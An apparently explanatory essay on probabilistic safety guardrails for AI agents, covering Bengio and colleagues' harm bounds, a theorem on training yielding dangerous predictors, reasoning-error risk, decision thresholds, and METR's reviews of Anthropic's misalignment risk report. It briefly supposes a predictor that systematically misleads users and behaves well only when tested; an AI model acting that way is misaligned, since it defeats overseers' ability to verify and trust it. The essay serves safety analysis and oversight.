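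The guarantee usually requires a very small α. If the true theory started with a weight of one in a million, a 95% guarantee needs an α below one in 20 million. The method then keeps a pessimistic theory until the evidence has reduced its weight to almost nothing. Suppose two theories started with equal weight and differ only in the chance of a catastrophe per action, which is one in ten million under the first and one in a million under the second. The method would drop the second only after about 19 million actions without a catastrophe, which would take about 19 years at the company's present rate.

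Theories that disagree only about the catastrophe can't be separated quickly, but theories that also disagree about common events are much easier to separate. If the theory that the backups are corrupt implies that one routine restoration in ten will fail, a few dozen successful restorations could nearly rule it out. The bound can therefore use evidence that a count of catastrophes leaves out.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from an unchanging source. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. With enough data, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true probability. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

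They tested both bounds on an "exploding bandit", a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. Each option has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features count towards the reward. The reward is the number of those features the chosen option has, plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the game ends, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with its safety. There are 1,024 possible rules, few enough for the predictor to calculate every posterior weight exactly.

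Across 10,000 games per setting, a guardrail with α near 1 blocked few actions, and the bandit often exploded. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. With large values of α, the guardrail also usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. A 95% guarantee in this game requires an α below about one in 20,000, which would presumably make the guardrail overcautious.

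The experiment shows how the method trades safety against usefulness, but it doesn't test tiny probabilities. The guardrail's thresholds went as high as 10%, and the true rule was always among the 1,024 candidates.

### When the true theory is missing

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a short note, mainly criticizes the assumption that the true theory is among the candidates. It argues that the guarantee is circular, because to confirm that some candidate describes the world correctly, a developer would need to verify the system's world model, which is the problem the bound was supposed to solve. If the assumption fails, according to the note, the bound gives no protection at all. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the note under its rule against AI-written work, but its argument can still be checked against the original paper.

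The reasoning is less circular than the note suggests, because a developer doesn't need to know which theory is right, only that the right one is on the list. Adding theories makes this more plausible but also makes the guardrail less useful. In the extreme, the list could contain every theory that a computer program can express, with less prior weight for longer programs. It would then include the truth if the world follows computable rules. But a theory that takes 100 bits to write down might start with a weight of about one in 10³⁰, and α would have to be even smaller. With α that small, so many pessimistic theories would survive that the guardrail would block nearly everything.

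Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain that when data are independent and the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, which is the expected extra penalty in log score. This is some reassurance about ordinary predictions. But underestimating the probability of a rare harm a hundredfold adds little to that penalty, so the closest theory overall could easily make such an error about a catastrophe.

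The data also include only the harms that people noticed. Suppose one theory predicts when a loss occurs and another predicts when the accountants record one. As long as the accountants find every loss, the two theories make identical predictions, so no evidence can separate them. With a small enough α, the method probably keeps both, and if the true theory counts tampering with the accounts as a harm, a guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper. But once a loss goes unrecorded, the evidence begins to favour the wrong theory, the one that predicts what the accountants record.

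In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio lists excessive caution and the difficulty of searching for a cautious theory while an agent waits among the open problems. He suggests that partial explanations might be enough, like the cautious stories people tell before a dangerous decision about what could go wrong. A company could apply the idea informally now by getting forecasts from several independently built models and acting on the highest estimate of harm that it can't rule out. This wouldn't guarantee safety, since all the models may have missed the same cause of harm.

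### The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor

No computer can calculate the posterior exactly for a realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate it. Bengio argues that more computing power can improve the approximation without more data. But a network could be close to the posterior on most questions and still underestimate harm in the particular pattern that allows a disaster. LawZero's theorem limits the chance of getting such a network.

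Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event H by more than the limit for the whole deployment, compared with a system that always abstains. They sort all possible predictors into "loss bands", groups with nearly the same training loss, and define two factors:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's parameters are random.
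- C_bad is the most by which training multiplies that share within any band.

The theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

At any stage of training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance of a dangerous result is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the chance of a dangerous result is at most one in a million.

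The difficult part is showing that the two factors are small. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues argue that the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their mental-health example, the harm occurs only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or one in 10^20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. If one fault in a network caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%.

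The argument about C_bad is that training ignores the consequences of a predictor's answers, so it could favour a dangerous predictor only if danger happened to be connected to something training does reward, such as accuracy. This is a good reason to expect less deliberate deception from such a predictor than from a system trained to achieve outcomes. But the argument doesn't give a value for C_bad, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

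The theorem also defines danger relative to the Bayesian posterior given the available data, rather than the true state of the world. Suppose the data contain no corrupted backups, so the posterior probability of a disastrous server change is one in ten million when the true probability is one in 10,000. A predictor that reproduces the posterior exactly will repeat this mistake, which won't count as a danger under the theorem's definition. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and this exclusion is the largest gap for a company worried about unprecedented losses.

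They also exclude deliberate misuse and hostile inputs, and leave deployments with several interacting predictors to future work. The theorem is therefore most relevant to a predictor that might systematically mislead its users. Calibration tests could miss this failure if the predictor behaved well whenever it was being tested.

Experiments can refute a claim that R_shell is small but can't certify it. Bengio and colleagues suggest training from many random starting points to find where the losses concentrate, then searching those loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would disprove the claim, but finding none in a random sample of 3,000 would show only that the share is below about one in 1,000, by the rule of three, and only if the testers could recognize every dangerous predictor. With a C_bad of 1,000, the theorem's upper bound on the chance of a dangerous result would then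 be 100%, which rules nothing out. A useful bound has to come from an argument about how the errors arise.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg examined tiny calculated risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They pointed out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, and X is the disaster, then

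P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. The two terms are

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the stated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Improving the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. To reduce the total, someone has to make an error less likely or show that a disaster would be unlikely even if the argument failed.

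An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, because its model leaves something out, or because someone miscalculated. A computer-checked proof nearly eliminates miscalculation, but it doesn't rule out the other two failures. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American physicists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. It reached 15, largely because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Checking their arithmetic more carefully would not have caught this mistake. Better checking also can't fix a safety proof for a water-treatment controller if its world model has no corroded valves, or the figure of one in 10^20,000 if the errors turn out to share a cause.

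For familiar actions, experience limits the second term, so this reasoning doesn't make every action look dangerous, even though no argument is certain. The company has released a million actions without a loss above $100 million. If those actions were independent, their average risk is probably below 3 in a million, even if the predictor's reasoning is wrong. A 0.1% chance of such an error would therefore add at most about 3 in a billion to the risk of a similar action, which is small compared with the average forecast of 1 in 5 million. When no agent has taken a kind of action before, there is no such record, and a figure like 1% may be reasonable.

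The chance of error is hard to estimate. To support an estimate of 0.1% from past performance alone, the company would need to have checked about 3,000 comparable arguments and found no serious error. Without that record, 0.1% is a judgment, and the company should show how its decision would change if the chance of error were 1%.

### From a probability to a decision

The threshold C/L comes from comparing expected costs. Releasing an action that adds a probability p of a loss L costs pL on average, so blocking it at a cost of C is worthwhile when pL > C, or p > C/L. If blocking costs $1,000 and the loss would be $100 million, the threshold is one in 100,000.

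That threshold is right for the true probability, but the company has only the predictor's forecast, and a year without a $100 million loss is consistent with forecasts that are up to 15 times too low. To protect against an error that large, the guardrail should block when the forecast exceeds one in 1.5 million, which is one in 100,000 divided by 15.

Suppose the lower threshold blocks another 2,000 actions a year, with an average forecast of one in 300,000, and blocking them costs $2 million. If the forecasts are right, this avoids only about $670,000 in expected losses, so the company is worse off. If the forecasts are 15 times too low, it avoids $10 million. The lower threshold pays for itself on average if these forecasts are at least three times too low.

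The fifteenfold factor is an upper bound, not a best estimate. A company that wanted only to minimize expected cost would use the average factor by which it thinks the forecasts are too low. If it thought the forecasts had an 80% chance of being right and a 20% chance of being 15 times too low, the average factor would be 3.8 and the threshold would be about one in 380,000. Using the upper bound is reasonable for a loss the company might not survive, because savings in other years can't compensate for bankruptcy. In that case the company also needs a risk budget.

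For an unprecedented action, the possibility of faulty reasoning may be enough to rule out automatic release, however low the forecast. With the figures above, that possibility alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which already equals the threshold.

The company can often reduce the possible loss instead. If it first applies a new server setting to 1% of its machines, in a way that can't affect the rest, the worst loss might fall from $100 million to $1 million. The threshold then rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, which the company has a realistic chance of checking. The company also needs to test the separation between machines, because the calculation is wrong if a fault can spread.

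### Accepting some forecasts and rejecting others

The company also needs to set a passing rule in advance. For example, if the forecasts imply 20 losses above $1 million, it might accept them if at most 29 occur. If losses are independent, calibrated forecasts would pass about 98% of the time, while forecasts that put the risk at half its true level would pass only about 4% of the time. The actual count was 38, so the forecasts clearly fail.

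That doesn't make every forecast useless. If the company had chosen its groups in advance, it could accept the predictor for some actions and sizes of loss:

| Forecasts | Ratio of actual to forecast losses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All actions, losses above $10,000 | 1.02 (0.98 to 1.06) | Use as they are |
| Actions other than server changes, losses above $1 million | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.4) | Use, allowing for a 1.4-fold underestimate |
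| Server changes, losses above $1 million | 5.2 (3.4 to 7.6) | Reject until a new version passes; people approve the changes |
| Familiar actions other than server changes, losses above $100 million | No losses; 0 to 15 for all actions together | Use provisionally with the lower threshold |
| Actions unlike any on record | No evidence | Ignore low forecasts; limit the damage or refer to a person |

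The fourth decision is the least certain, because the fifteenfold bound is an average over all released actions and the error could be larger for a particular kind of payment. Before relying on the bound, the company should check it with simulation and with a test that withholds known extremes. If either suggests an underestimate by a factor of more than 15, the company should use the larger factor or reject the forecasts.

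Someone outside the company should be able to reach the same decisions, or dispute them, from its written report. That report should contain:

- the exact claim, including the predictor's version, the kinds of action and harm, the time limit and the alternative to each action;
- the rule for passing, with proof that the company fixed it before the test;
- the number of cases, forecast losses and actual losses at each size, with intervals that allow for clustering;
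- the count of hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives at the guardrail's threshold, with blocked actions listed separately if their outcomes are unknown;
- the log score, the reliability diagram, the tests of frequency and severity, and the number of probabilities that clipping changed;
- every reference probability, how the evaluators searched for routes to harm, and which planted hazards they missed;
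- the results for repeated attempts at the same task, and for kinds of event withheld from training;
- the assumptions that no test supports, and how the decision changes if each is wrong;
- who carried out the evaluation, what they could see, and what the company could remove from their report;
- the changes that would end the approval.

### A review of a low-risk claim

Outside evaluators have already had to judge a company's claim that a catastrophe is unlikely. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the AI developer Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The claim is about the behavior of Anthropic's models rather than a consequence predictor, but the evaluators also lacked past catastrophes to check it against.

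Anthropic divided the argument into eight main claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes these phrases to mean 1% and 60% will calculate a remaining risk of 0.4%. A reader who takes them to mean 0.1% and 90% will get 0.01%, 40 times lower. People need to agree on numbers for such claims before anyone can test them. Cotra (2026) complains more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify.

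In October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

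The evaluators therefore accepted the conclusion without accepting much of the argument for it. Their judgment was based on the model's limited capabilities, so it no longer applies once a more capable model arrives. Similarly, an outside reviewer might find the system at the company with the payment agents safe because no agent could move more than $1 million. That finding would not be evidence that the predictor's forecasts were right, and the approval should end if the company raised the limit.

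Jurkovic and colleagues also disclose the restrictions on their review. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the section on AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this danger. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether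 any finding depended significantly on the redactions.
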